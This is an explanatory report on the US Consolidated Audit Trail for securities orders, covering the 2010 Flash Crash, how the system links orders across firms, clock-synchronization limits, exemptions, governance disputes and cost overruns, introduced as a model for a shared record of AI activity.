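# The Consolidated Audit Trail and the case for a shared record of AI activity

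## The 2010 Flash Crash and the records regulators lacked

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a United States database of stock and options trading. Exchanges and brokerage firms must report to it whenever an order arrives, is changed or canceled, moves from one firm to another, or results in a trade. The database links these reports so that an investigator can follow an order from start to finish, even across several firms. It covers listed stocks, stocks that trade over the counter (away from an exchange), and listed options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a security at a set price.

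The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees U.S. securities markets, proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail in May 2010, shortly after a sudden market collapse that its staff spent months trying to reconstruct. The system arrived late and over budget, but it is a rare working example of competing companies reporting to a common record so that someone else can find out what happened among them. Artificial intelligence creates a similar need because one company may supply a model, another may build it into a product, and a third may run the website or payment service on which the product acts, with each keeping its own logs.

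### Twenty minutes in May

US stocks were already falling on Thursday 6 May 2010 as traders worried about Greek government debt. By 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 3.9 percent. It lost roughly another 5.5 percent in the next five minutes, then recovered most of that in a minute and a half. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, gave Congress this chronology five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). One stock opened above $40, traded for a penny, and closed above $40. The final official report on what people soon called the Flash Crash found no single culprit. According to the summary in *Crash Cart* (2010) by Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, one institution's trading program sold 75,000 futures contracts worth over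 $4 billion in a nervous market, and the disruption spread as traders moved to other venues. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

That spread was hard to follow. Schapiro told Congress that after the crash of October 1987, investigators could concentrate on trades in one or two markets. By 2009, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 25.1 percent of the trading in its listed stocks, down from 79.1 percent four years earlier. Rival exchanges and private trading venues had taken the rest, and computers moved orders among them in milliseconds. Between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the 2010 crash, more than 17 million trades took place in listed stocks.

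SEC economists wanted to know whether buyers had disappeared before or after prices collapsed. To find out, they needed the order books, the lists of unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price, for thousands of stocks. *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the SEC release that adopted the audit trail rule, describes the attempt. Staff first tried to build the books from the exchanges' and brokers' existing audit trails. They could link enough data to show trading in a particular stock over a particular period, but could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They then combined order-book data from the four exchanges that could supply it, more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months, and the result contained an estimated 90 percent of the day's trade and order activity.

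By early July, the CFTC had finished a second-by-second analysis of the main stock-index futures contract, which traded on one exchange that held the whole order book. The CFTC also had only that contract to study, while the SEC had thousands of stocks. But the central finding, that buying interest fell sharply in the futures market before it did in stocks, required both reconstructions, so it had to wait for the SEC's slower one. The agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and the final report on 30 September.

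### Who handles an order, and who polices it

An order starts with a customer, who may be a retiree selling 100 shares or a pension fund selling a million. The customer gives it to a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. That firm may send the order to an exchange, pass it to another broker-dealer, or trade against it from its own holdings. An exchange may route the order to another exchange. After a trade, a clearing broker, which may be yet another firm, handles payment and delivery.

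The SEC supervises all of these firms but leaves most day-to-day enforcement to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The SROs are the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees broker-dealers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) lists 26 exchanges alongside FINRA. Each SRO must enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its own members. The exchanges also compete with one another for orders.

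A dishonest trader can exploit the division of oversight between self-regulatory organizations (SROs). In a scheme the SEC calls order layering, a trader enters many orders without intending to trade on them, to give a false impression of demand. When other people react, the trader profits from the price they now offer and cancels the fake orders. If the orders go through several brokers to several exchanges, each SRO may see only a few unremarkable cancellations. An investigator who suspects layering has to find out who sent and cancelled the orders, and through which firms.

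Regulators need a standing record to which competing firms must report in one format, so that investigators can routinely reconstruct events that involved several firms. Such a record can be called shared evidence infrastructure.

- Reporting is compulsory for all the firms involved, since the one that stays out may be the one where the trail begins.
- Investigators can link the reports, which takes common identifiers or matching details, and clocks that agree.
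- The record exists before anyone asks for it, because firms report as a matter of routine, whether or not anybody suspects anything.

### What the older records could answer

US regulators had plenty of data in 2010. Their oldest tool was the blue sheet, named after the blue forms they used to mail to brokers to fill in by hand. Electronic blue sheets (EBS) replaced the paper in the late 1980s. Brokers had to answer, and their answers gave the customer's name, address and tax number, which no other source offered. But blue sheets were nearly useless for the layering question, because they covered only completed trades and left out cancelled orders. They gave the date of a trade but usually not the time, and the same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. The SEC estimated that rebuilding one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of separate requests. A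 complete reply to any of them could take days or weeks.

The Order Audit Trail System (OATS) came much closer. FINRA's predecessor built it under a 1996 settlement, after the SEC accused it of failing to investigate its members. Brokers reported the receipt, routing, change, cancellation and execution of each order by the end of the business day, so the record existed before regulators asked for it. But in May 2010 OATS covered only Nasdaq-listed and over-the-counter stocks. It did not identify customers, and it effectively stopped tracking an order once a broker sent it to an exchange, as the SEC explained in the release proposing the new rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010).

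Even within OATS's limits, linking records took a lot of work. FINRA ran over 40 billion checks a day on the incoming data and rejected almost 425,000 reports, which brokers then had to correct. When one firm reported sending an order but the other never reported receiving it, neither fixed the mismatch. In the winter of 2011–12, about 0.5 percent of each day's events stayed unmatched for this reason, and the SEC put the share at more than double that over a period of about 26 months. Even a share this small could help someone hide a trail.

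The exchanges' own audit trails varied widely. NYSE members had to record their orders in detail but handed the data over only on request, and the trail ended if an order went to a non-member. The options exchanges had a joint system, fully in place by 2005, but each kept its part in a different format. Some stock exchanges required only the ordinary business records that every broker must keep. An order that moved between exchanges could get a new identifier at each one, and no rule required the receiving exchange to keep the previous identifier. One SRO could not look directly into another's records. A voluntary group of exchanges, the Intermarket Surveillance Group, shared some data, but FINRA and the NYSE's parent company said that the shared file named only the clearing broker for each trade and that nobody validated the entries.

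Market data feeds, which exchanges sell to traders, made it possible to reconstruct the Flash Crash. They are good evidence of what offers stood in the market at a given moment, but they do not identify the customers behind those offers. In 2010, the exchanges that could supply full order books covered only part of the market.

Investigators therefore had to combine several sources. To establish when a particular customer had traded, staff took execution times from an SRO's audit trail and customer names from blue sheets, with no automated way to match them. They then went back to the broker for a third set of data from its order-handling system. This process could take many months. The SEC admitted that investigators sometimes did not establish when the trades had occurred and worked with data that was easier to get.

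When the SEC asked for views in 2003, one commenter objected that brokers' books already held all the customer and trading information a regulator would want, and that most firms saw no case for paying to send it to every market. The commenter had a fair point about the quantity of information, but each firm's internal log followed its own conventions and stopped when an order left the firm. Federal rules required firms to record the details of each order, but not its route or a unique identifier. The SEC considered cheaper repairs, such as standardizing the existing trails or giving every regulator access to all of them. It rejected both because regulators would still have had to wait for data or search several repositories.

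An incident report is written after the event and depends on whatever evidence investigators can collect. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) shows these limits. Twelve days after the crash, the two staffs had found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. They also warned that data collection across the markets was "neither standardized nor fully automated". A flight recorder is more like the audit trail, since it runs before anything goes wrong and airlines must carry it, but it documents only one aircraft. The audit trail has the harder task of combining records from many firms that each saw part of the same event.

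### Did the crash produce the rule?

The usual account is that the crash prompted the CAT. The Fiscal Times reported that the crash left the SEC "shocked at how hard it was to understand what happened", and that the agency proposed an audit trail in response. Judge Brasher (2025) was more guarded in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a ruling on how to pay for the CAT, and traced the dissatisfaction with existing records to the crash "at least in part". The timing suggests a connection, since the SEC proposed the rule on 26 May, twenty days after the crash.

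The work began well before the crash. In *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* (2010), delivered on the day of the proposal, Schapiro said that she had convened a task force from across the agency "last summer", meaning 2009, to develop it. She had told Congress the same on 11 May, adding that she expected the Commission to take up the proposal within weeks. In October 2009, FINRA's chairman, Richard Ketchum, had complained that regulators were looking at "an incomplete picture of the market", according to Vote Smart's *Unusual Market Activity*, an op-ed from the week after the crash.

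Similar complaints go back at least two decades. A 1990 Senate report said that blue sheets suited narrow investigations but were not designed for reconstructing a market. The SEC ordered or pushed forward separate audit trails in settlements with FINRA's predecessor in 1996, the NYSE in 1999 and four options exchanges in 2000, each time after accusing them of poor policing. In 2003 the SEC sought comment on a Nasdaq petition asking that every market trading Nasdaq-listed stocks adopt an audit trail identical to OATS. Nasdaq had a commercial interest as well as a public-spirited one, since its competitors did not all impose the same reporting. In 2004 a commenter on a later SEC paper warned that uneven rules might encourage traders to do business wherever regulators collected the least data.

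The 2010 release fits this longer history. Its main text cites manipulation, insider trading and the scattering of orders across markets as reasons for the rule. The sections on why the rule is needed do not name the Flash Crash, though one example, an "extreme market movement over a limited period of time", readily brings it to mind.

The crash added pressure for an audit trail and illustrated the need for one very well. American Banker's *SEC Seeks Audit Trail on Market Data* reported that month that the crash had pushed the SEC to speed up a project already under way, and Schapiro spoke of "greater urgency" for several pending proposals. Nobody can say how long the draft would otherwise have waited, because Schapiro's forecast of a vote within weeks came after the crash. The circuit breaker for individual stocks, which pauses trading when a price moves too far too fast, is the measure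 that most clearly resulted from the events of 6 May. Schapiro and the heads of the main markets agreed on the outline of stronger circuit breakers within four days.

By 2012 the SEC was citing the crash in its case for an audit trail. It wrote that an audit trail would likely have made the reconstruction much quicker, though the futures market, where the $4 billion sale took place, lies outside its jurisdiction. The industry mostly supported the idea, and only two of 56 commenters opposed the proposal outright, but many objected to its requirement that firms report in real time. The SEC dropped that requirement in the final rule, Rule 613, which set the reporting deadline no earlier than 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Data reported on that schedule can help regulators find the cause of a crash but arrives too late to help them stop one in progress.

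The main dates since then are these:

- **May 2010:** the SEC proposes the audit trail.
- **July 2012:** the SEC adopts Rule 613, which orders the SROs to build the system jointly.
- **November 2016:** the SEC approves the CAT NMS Plan, the SROs' agreement on how to build, run and pay for it ("NMS" stands for national market system).
- **2020:** broker-dealers begin reporting, in phases.
- **July 2024:** the SROs tell the SEC that the CAT is fully implemented, although blue sheets were still in use in April 2026, as the SEC noted.
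- **April 2026:** the SEC begins a comprehensive review of the CAT and asks for public comment on its purpose, governance, funding and security.

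## How the audit trail links an order across firms

Under the method the SROs chose, each firm keeps its own order numbers, and when one firm passes an order to another, both report a few matching details about the handover. The simplest method would be for every firm that handles an order to use the same number for it. The SEC proposed something close to this in 2010, but brokers objected that they would have to rebuild their order systems, and the 2012 rule left room for another method.

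FINRA CAT, the contractor that runs the database, uses those details to join one firm's reports to the next firm's. This process is called lifecycle linkage, or a "daisy chain approach" in the CAT NMS Plan, which the SEC quotes in its 2026 review. FINRA CAT then gives all the joined reports a single code, the CAT-Order-ID, that an investigator can use to pull up the order's whole history.

### What firms report, and by when

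Each step in handling an order is a reportable event. Brokers follow the *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), published by CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the system. The specifications list 39 kinds of report for stocks and further sets for options. The broker that first receives or creates an order files a New Order report. If it sends the order to another firm, it files an Order Route report, and the receiving firm files an Order Accepted report. Other reports cover changes, cancellations, trades, and moves between desks inside one firm. After a trade, the firm that places the shares in customers' accounts, usually the clearing broker, files an allocation report.

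A New Order report has 47 fields, 12 of which apply only to alternative trading systems, the private venues that compete with exchanges. The broker gives its own order ID, the stock's symbol, the time it received the order, the price and quantity, whether the customer is buying or selling, how long the order stays open, and any special handling instructions. It also gives a Firm Designated ID, a code that the broker creates for each trading account and must use consistently. For a customer's account, this code cannot be the real account number. Regulators use a separate code, the CAT Customer ID (CCID), to follow one customer across several brokers.

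Brokers can send their reports during the day or in one batch after the close, and they can hire an agent to send them. The deadline is 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. For brokers, the CAT's trading day ends at 4:15 p.m., so a broker that receives an order at 2:20 p.m. on Monday must report it by Tuesday morning, but has until Wednesday morning to report one it receives at 11:40 p.m.

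FINRA CAT first checks that it can read the file, then looks for missing or impossible values in each record, and finally tries to link the records. It sends errors back with an identifying number, which the broker includes with the repair. Repairs are due by 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the event, which is Thursday for Monday afternoon's order.

Regulators wait longer for corrected and linked data. The CAT NMS Plan, as the SEC approved it in 2016, set a deadline of 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day. Until recently, regulators also received interim CAT-Order-IDs every day, which showed provisional links before brokers had finished their corrections. In March 2026 the SEC approved a package of cost-saving changes, which the law firm Katten summarized in *The CAT's New Diet*. FINRA CAT now produces interim IDs only when authorized staff at the SEC or an SRO ask for them. The package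 also changed the timetable for giving data to regulators. CAT LLC had also wanted to shorten the linkage process from four days to two, but the final amendment left that out.

Under the same package, FINRA CAT no longer rebuilds an order's history when a report arrives after the final version has been assembled. The SEC kept provisions that let regulators see and analyze late reports, but an investigator may have to add them to the order's history by hand. This matters most for firms that often report late, which a regulator might also want to examine.

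### One order, fourteen reports

Suppose a customer asks a broker, Alder, to buy 1,000 shares of XYZ at no more than $20. Alder sends the order to a second broker, Birch. Birch splits it between two exchanges, with 600 shares going to North and 400 to South. North fills all 600. South fills 150, and half a minute later the customer cancels the remaining 250.

The firms' reports would look roughly like this, with invented names and numbers. The table uses the brokers' terms for the exchanges' reports too.

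| Time (a.m.) | Reporting firm | Report | Firm's own order ID | Routed order ID | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.120 | Alder | New Order | A-17 | | 1,000 |
| 10:00:00.150 | Alder | Order Route to Birch | A-17 | R-501 | 1,000 |
| 10:00:00.153 | Birch | Order Accepted from Alder | B-204 | R-501 | 1,000 |
| 10:00:00.160 | Birch | Order Route to North | B-204 | R-901 | 600 |
| 10:00:00.161 | Birch | Order Route to South | B-204 | R-902 | 400 |
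| 10:00:00.162 | North | Order Accepted from Birch | N-33 | R-901 | 600 |
| 10:00:00.163 | South | Order Accepted from Birch | S-71 | R-902 | 400 |
| 10:00:00.170 | North | Trade | N-33 | | 600 |
| 10:00:01.400 | South | Trade | S-71 | | 150 |
| 10:00:30.010 | Alder | Route Cancelled to Birch | A-17 | R-501 | 250 |
| 10:00:30.020 | Birch | Route Cancelled to South | B-204 | R-902 | 250 |
| 10:00:30.025 | South | Order Cancelled | S-71 | | 250 |
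| 10:00:30.030 | Birch | Order Cancelled | B-204 | | 250 |
| 10:00:30.040 | Alder | Order Cancelled | A-17 | | 250 |

Alder and Birch must also say when they received the request to cancel, either in a separate report or, as here, by adding the time to their Order Cancelled reports.

FINRA CAT first groups each firm's reports by order ID. All four of Alder's reports have the order ID A-17, and Birch's five have B-204. An order ID only has to be unique in combination with the firm, the stock and the date and time when the firm assigned it, so another broker could use A-17 on the same day without causing confusion. This step produces four histories, one for each firm.

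The routed order ID links the four histories. Alder attached the ID R-501 when it sent the order to Birch, and Birch copied the ID into its own report. To match a route between two brokers, FINRA CAT compares the sender, the receiver, the date, the stock and the routed order ID. For a route to an exchange, it also compares the session, the name of the electronic connection the broker used. Matching the routes from Alder to Birch, from Birch to North and from Birch to South joins the four histories into one, and all fourteen reports get the same CAT-Order-ID.

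An investigator could start from the 150-share trade at South, work back through Birch to the customer's account code at Alder, and then find the 600 shares bought at North.

The match does not use price or quantity, and CAT LLC says it does not depend on timestamps or the sequence of events either. If Birch's clock were slow and its Order Accepted report appeared to come before Alder's Order Route report, the link would still hold.

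### When a report is wrong or missing

Suppose Birch writes R-510 instead of R-501 when it accepts the order. Alder's route no longer matches Birch's receipt, so the order's history splits into two parts. Alder's part has the customer's account code but no trades, while the other has the trades at North and South but no customer. An investigator who suspected order layering could see that somebody cancelled 250 shares at South but could not tell who had placed the order with Alder. The times and quantities would suggest a match, but two large brokers can pass many 1,000-share orders in a popular stock between them in a second.

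Small differences can have the same effect. Most brokers have several identifiers, since each SRO assigns its own. If Alder reports a route under one of them and Birch names Alder by another, the link fails even though both identifiers are genuine. The two firms have to agree on which to use, and FINRA CAT publishes a daily list of defaults for firms that have not agreed. FINRA CAT also ignores leading zeros in a routed order ID, because some systems drop them. Some exchanges remove spaces or special characters from the IDs that brokers send, so brokers have to check each exchange's instructions.

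Links also fail when a broker repeats an ID. If Alder sends Birch two orders for XYZ on the same day and labels both R-501, FINRA CAT cannot match each receipt to its route, and it returns all the reports involved as unlinked. This can happen by accident because brokers often run several connections to the same partner, and common messaging standards only require an ID to be unique within one connection. FINRA CAT does not consider the connection when it matches orders between brokers.

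If Birch fails to report at all, the history breaks into three pieces, one each from Alder, North and South. But the gap is easy to see, because Alder's report names Birch as the receiver and the two exchanges' reports name it as the sender. FINRA CAT gives feedback to firms named in other firms' unlinked reports, so both Alder and Birch would hear about the problem. A handover would usually stay hidden in the CAT only if both firms cooperated to hide it, or at least made the same mistake.

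Rejected orders are an exception. A firm that rejects an order does not report receiving it, so the sender's route has nothing to match. The sender marks the route as rejected, and FINRA CAT does not return an error if it finds no matching report. A sender may also use this mark when it has received no reply within a period that it sets itself. The arrangement is sensible, but a broker that misused the mark would avoid the automatic check. Katten reports that the March 2026 amendment ends the requirement to report rejected messages, although CAT LLC's June specification still includes the field for this mark.

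Reports that link correctly can also contain errors. If Alder reports an order for 10,000 shares and Birch reports receiving 1,000, the two records still link because quantity is not used to match them. Anyone comparing the records would notice the difference, but an incorrect account code is harder to catch. FINRA CAT checks that the code exists, was active on the day and belongs to at least one customer. If Alder mistakenly uses another real customer's code, the report passes, and no other firm in the chain knows enough about the customer to contradict it.

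### How much error the system tolerates

Rule 613 defines the error rate as the share of reportable events whose data does not fully and accurately reflect what happened. The CAT NMS Plan set an initial ceiling of 5 percent. FINRA used a similar standard to decide when it could retire OATS. Over at least 180 days, brokers' average error rate had to be no more than 5 percent on first submission and no more than 2 percent after correction, counting both invalid records and failed links. FINRA retired OATS on 1 September 2021 after concluding, according to the SEC, that the CAT was accurate and reliable enough.

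The 2 percent limit is four times the 0.5 percent of events that OATS failed to match, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The limit was the most FINRA would accept, not the rate the CAT achieved, and the CAT attempts many links that OATS did not. Even a very low error rate affects many events at this scale. The CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024, so an error in one event in a million would have affected 154 million of them.

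These rates also leave out errors that no check can detect, so Alder's report with the wrong customer's code would count as correct. An average can also hide a firm that performs badly, and an investigator cares mostly about the firms in the case.

### Clocks that disagree

Linkage shows which firm passed an order to which. To determine whether one trader acted before another whose order took a different path, investigators also need timestamps from synchronized clocks.

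Brokers must record electronic events to the millisecond, and FINRA CAT accepts times down to a billionth of a second. Because a precise time can still be wrong if the clock is off, the 2016 plan limited how far clocks could drift from the official time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For electronic events, exchange clocks could be off by up to 100 microseconds (a tenth of a millisecond) and broker clocks by up to 50 milliseconds. Clocks that a broker used only for manual events or allocation reports could be off by up to one second.

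The SEC's November 2026 proposal would put clock requirements into federal rules. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Clocks used only for manual orders and allocations would have to be within one second. Firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

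Fifty milliseconds is a long time in a market where computers react in a few milliseconds. Suppose Alder cancels an order at 10:00:00.100. At 10:00:00.150, Birch sends an unrelated order in the same stock for one of its own customers. Alder's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast, so it reports 10:00:00.140. Birch's clock runs 30 milliseconds slow, so it reports 10:00:00.120. Both clocks are within the limit, but the record shows Birch acting 20 milliseconds before Alder, when it actually acted 50 milliseconds after.

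In general, each broker's clock can be off by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction, so the two together can distort the gap between events by up to 100:

true gap = recorded gap ± 100 milliseconds

A record that puts Birch 20 milliseconds ahead could therefore mean that Birch was first by as much as 120 milliseconds or that Alder was first by as much as 80. The times alone establish the order only when they are more than 100 milliseconds apart. That threshold is 0.2 milliseconds for two exchanges under the 2016 limits, and two seconds for two manual clocks. Rounding to the nearest second can add to the two seconds.

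Other evidence can often help show which event came first. If both brokers sent their messages to North, North's records show which arrived first, although that message was not necessarily sent first. Alternative trading systems must also give each event the sequence number from the computer that matches their orders, which establishes the sequence of events within each system.

The linked reports can help correct for differences between the firms' clocks. Suppose that Birch's Order Accepted reports that day consistently showed times 65 milliseconds earlier than Alder's matching Order Routes. An order cannot arrive before it is sent, so Birch's clock must have been at least 65 milliseconds behind Alder's. With that correction, Birch's apparent lead of 20 milliseconds becomes a lead of at least 45 milliseconds for Alder. This works only if the difference between the clocks stayed steady through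 the day, which the firms' synchronization logs could help show.

When a broker takes an order by phone, which counts as a manual event, the report gives the time of the call, which may be given only to the second, and the time someone entered the order into an electronic system, to the millisecond. If the broker types the order in during the call, both fields show the same time. Orders that arrive by email or instant message also count as manual. The two times show delays, such as ten minutes between a customer's call and the broker's first action on the order, but the first depends on a person recording it honestly.

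### Combined and split orders

Splitting an order is fairly easy to record. In the example, Birch filed two Order Routes under the same order ID. If a trading desk instead cuts an order into smaller ones with new IDs, it reports each as a child order and gives the parent's ID.

Linking orders is harder when a firm combines them. Suppose three of Birch's customers want 500, 300 and 200 shares of XYZ, and Birch decides to buy all 1,000 with one order. It files a New Order report for the combined order, marks it as a representative order, and lists the three customer orders it represents. If the market fills only 750 shares, Birch also has to report how it divided them. An even-handed split would give the customers 375, 225 and 150 shares. Without these further reports, regulators would see one trade in the market and three customer orders that appeared unfilled, and could not tell whether Birch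 had favored one of the customers.

The SROs introduced this requirement in stages, according to an earlier edition of the rulebook, CAT LLC's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2023). From June 2020, brokers had to link a representative stock order to its source only if it stood for a single order, the broker's system already connected the two electronically, and any fills passed between them automatically. Links became mandatory for combined stock orders in April 2021 and for combined options orders in December 2021.

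Certain representative orders remain temporarily exempt. The 2026 specification's list of revisions records five extensions of this relief, the latest to 31 January 2028. The repeated extensions suggest that some brokers' systems still cannot easily connect a customer's order to the one they send to market, though regulators may also not consider the missing links worth the cost.

The audit trail is also weak at the end of an order's life. Allocation reports show which accounts received shares, but firms do not have to link these reports to particular orders or trades. The firm that allocates the shares may be different from the broker that took the order, and each registers its own account codes. An investigator can look for accounts that belong to the same customer, but if the customer traded the same stock several times in a day, the investigator may not be able to tell which trade supplied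 which shares.

### Spoken offers and quotes that are not yet orders

Some options exchanges still have trading floors, where brokers call out orders and market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) answer with prices. A computer can easily copy an electronic message into a report, but someone has to write down what people say on the floor, which is slow and easy to get wrong in a busy crowd.

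The SEC first exempted manual responses to price requests from reporting in 2020. Its current relief, which lasts until 31 July 2030, also covers market makers' spoken quotes on exchange floors and floor brokers' announcements of orders that firms already report from their electronic systems. Trades are still recorded, and when two people make an options trade on the floor, the exchange supplies an ID that links the broker's report to the exchange's. Regulators lose the record of the conversation around the trade, including offers that nobody accepted. That gap would matter if someone complained that a market maker had called out a price and then refused to honor it.

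Requests for quotes raised a related problem. A broker with a large order may ask several dealers for a price before choosing one. The broker does not have to report its request, but it must report any answers that arrive electronically and that it could trade on at once. The dealers must report these answers too, including those that did not win. But many answers are closer to an indication of interest and can't be traded on at once, because one side must first send a further message.

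The CAT was due to start collecting these answers, which the SEC calls "not immediately actionable", on 1 August 2024. CAT LLC had added new report types and fields for them. In May 2024 the SEC postponed the requirement for two years, and in January 2026 it granted an exemption with no end date. CAT LLC plans to remove the requirement from the live system on 14 December 2026.

The argument for leaving out dealers' answers that need another step is that they are hardly orders, and that any order that follows goes into the CAT anyway. But leaving them out makes it harder to investigate how dealers competed for a trade. If five dealers answer and one wins, the CAT may show only the winner's order, and a regulator who suspects that the others deliberately gave poor prices has to ask the firms for their messages.

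In another case the SEC dropped a reporting requirement without losing the information. Brokers often set up an electronic connection so that the same instructions apply to every order sent through it. Since January 2026, the sender no longer has to repeat those settings in each report, but the receiving firm must still report every important term of the order, including terms that came from the connection. Regulators can no longer check one firm's account of those settings against the other's.

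The audit trail also ends when a broker sends an order to a foreign firm that does not report to the CAT. There is no receipt to match, and FINRA CAT does not attempt a link. An order arriving from such a firm is recorded as a New Order, as if it had originated with the broker that received it, so a regulator who wants to know who placed it has to ask abroad.

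## Joint ownership, delays and rising costs

The SEC ordered the audit trail in Rule 613 but left the exchanges and FINRA to build it. Exchanges that compete for orders had to agree on a design, hire a contractor and arrange the funding. Twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule, the exchanges and FINRA told it that the system was complete. The system now costs more than two and a half times as much to run as the SEC estimated in 2016, and a couple of years ago it cost almost four times the estimate.

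### One exchange, one vote

Each SRO owns an equal share of CAT LLC and has one vote on its Operating Committee, so an exchange with a tiny share of trading has the same vote as the NYSE. The committee approves the budget, selects the contractor and makes nearly all other decisions, some by a majority of its members and others by two-thirds. It generally meets every two weeks. Joining is fairly cheap. MIAX Sapphire, a new options exchange, paid $589,232 to join in 2024, according to CAT LLC's *Financial Statements December 31, 2024 and 2023* (2026).

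Each SRO has one vote, but a few companies own most of the exchanges and so control most of the votes. Cboe and Nasdaq own six exchanges each, the NYSE's parent owns five and MIAX owns four. FINRA, which has only one vote, has complained to the SEC that these four groups hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on the other SROs. Cboe, Nasdaq and the NYSE group together have 17 votes, three more than they need for a majority and one short of two-thirds.

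In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked whether each group should have a single vote instead. With the current members, that would leave ten votes, four for the groups and six for FINRA and the independent exchanges. The plan that governs the public price feed for stocks already works roughly this way, but it gives a second vote to any group or exchange with more than 15 percent of the market.

FINRA is also in an awkward position because it has a say in the company that pays the contractor, FINRA CAT, which is FINRA's own subsidiary. However, the CAT NMS Plan has a procedure for excluding members from particular votes, and FINRA could not carry a vote alone anyway.

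Brokers have no vote, but Rule 613 gave them an Advisory Committee, whose members can attend meetings, receive information about the system and offer their views. The SROs can vote to continue a meeting without them, and the Operating Committee can withhold information it considers confidential. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that has fought the CAT's costs in court, told the SEC in 2023 that the Operating Committee had "completely ignored" the advisers' recommendations.

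The SEC cannot give the brokers votes. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the law behind these joint plans allows only SROs to vote on the plans' operating committees. There is also a decent argument for keeping brokers out, because the CAT exists partly to catch brokers who break the rules, and a broker with a vote could help decide what evidence regulators keep. But the exchanges have votes even though the SEC uses the same data to supervise them.

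### Four years to get a plan

The SROs were supposed to submit their plan in 2013. They wanted to collect contractors' bids before writing it, and the SEC extended the deadline twice. They filed the plan on 30 September 2014, then replaced the whole document in February 2015.

The SEC also took a long time. It published the plan for comment in spring 2016 and approved it on 15 November of that year, more than 20 months after receiving the final version and 52 months after adopting Rule 613.

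After that slow start, the schedule became tight. The exchanges had to begin reporting within a year of approval, and large brokers a year later. In January 2017 the SROs chose Thesys, a technology company, to build the database, passing over FINRA, which already ran OATS. Thesys had supplied the SEC with MIDAS, a system for analyzing market data, so it had experience with large volumes of trading records. But MIDAS collects market feeds and cannot follow an order through the brokers that handled it, which is the harder part of the CAT.

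Thesys did not have the system ready in time. The exchanges missed their November 2017 deadline and started reporting a year later. Large brokers were due to start in November 2018 but did not. In early 2019 the SROs replaced Thesys with a FINRA subsidiary, whose contract took effect on 29 March.

According to its accounts, CAT LLC guarantees $112.7 million in loans that the SROs made to its predecessor for costs before August 2019, which gives an idea of what they had spent by then. The loans paid for Thesys's work but also covered other costs, including FINRA CAT's first five months. At that point, no broker had reported an order.

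In April 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to start reporting to FINRA CAT in five phases, which gave firms time to connect their systems and let FINRA CAT handle simpler records first. Brokers began reporting stock orders in June. Options orders followed, then more complicated orders, and customer details came last.

An outside company ran the customer database as a subcontractor until April 2023, when CAT LLC and FINRA CAT agreed to move the work to FINRA CAT. The SROs declared the whole system complete on 15 July 2024.

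### Did the penalties work?

By 2020 the SEC had lost patience with the delays, and in May it adopted the Financial Accountability Amendments. The SROs had been paying for the system themselves and expected to recover part of the cost from brokers. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (16 March 2026) describes how the amendments set target dates for four milestones and reduced the amount the SROs could recover if they missed one.

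To reach the final milestone, full implementation, the SROs had to develop and test every function that Rule 613 and the CAT NMS Plan required, keep errors within the permitted rate, and let regulators analyze an order from its origin to the allocation of shares. The penalties covered spending from 22 June 2020 until full implementation, so they did not apply to money spent during the Thesys years.

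Brokers started reporting on the day the penalty period began. The SROs later set out to bill brokers for two-thirds of certain costs up to the end of 2021, apparently with no reduction for lateness. CAT LLC's *2025 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) describes the period covered by those costs as the period through the third milestone. These early results look good, but the SEC had adopted the amendments only five weeks before the first broker reports, when most of the work must already have been done. The SEC had proposed the penalties the previous September, though, and the SROs knew they were likely.

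The SROs did much worse on the last milestone, which they declared complete about eighteen months after its target date of the end of 2022. It is not clear that the delay will cost them money. The SEC granted them a temporary exemption that affects whether they met some of the milestones, and Citadel Securities challenged it in court on 17 July 2024, two days after the SROs announced that the last milestone was complete. The court has put the case on hold while the SEC reviews the CAT. The penalty for the last milestone would reduce the amount the SROs can charge brokers for costs they covered themselves between 2022 and mid-2024, but by July 2026 they had not filed to charge brokers for any of those costs.

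The penalties probably had little effect at the end because they were too easy to escape. The SEC could grant exemptions, and until September 2023 it had not approved a workable formula for charging brokers, so the SROs stood to lose only income they did not yet have. The penalties also depended only on dates. An SRO worried about missing a deadline had a reason to spend more to meet it, and the amendments did not reduce the amount it could recover if it overspent.

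### Estimates and outcomes

The SEC's 2016 estimates were far too low.

| | 2016 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $37.5–65 million | $518 million spent by the end of 2022 |
| Running it for a year | $36.5–55 million | $214 million in 2024 |
| Records or events in a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

The two cost estimates and the $518 million figure come from Judge Brasher's 2025 ruling, which puts the cost of setting up the CAT at eight times the SEC's estimate. This probably overstates the construction overrun. The CAT started operating in 2020, and cloud computing alone cost $136 million in 2022, so the $518 million seems to include a good deal of running costs.

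Judging by CAT LLC's accounts, most of the $518 million probably did not go to construction. By the end of 2023 the company had recorded $54.7 million in software development costs. Adding the $112.7 million in loans from before August 2019 gives about $167 million, or two and a half times the SEC's highest estimate. This total is only a rough measure of construction costs, because accounting rules count only some development work as an asset and the early loans also paid for other things.

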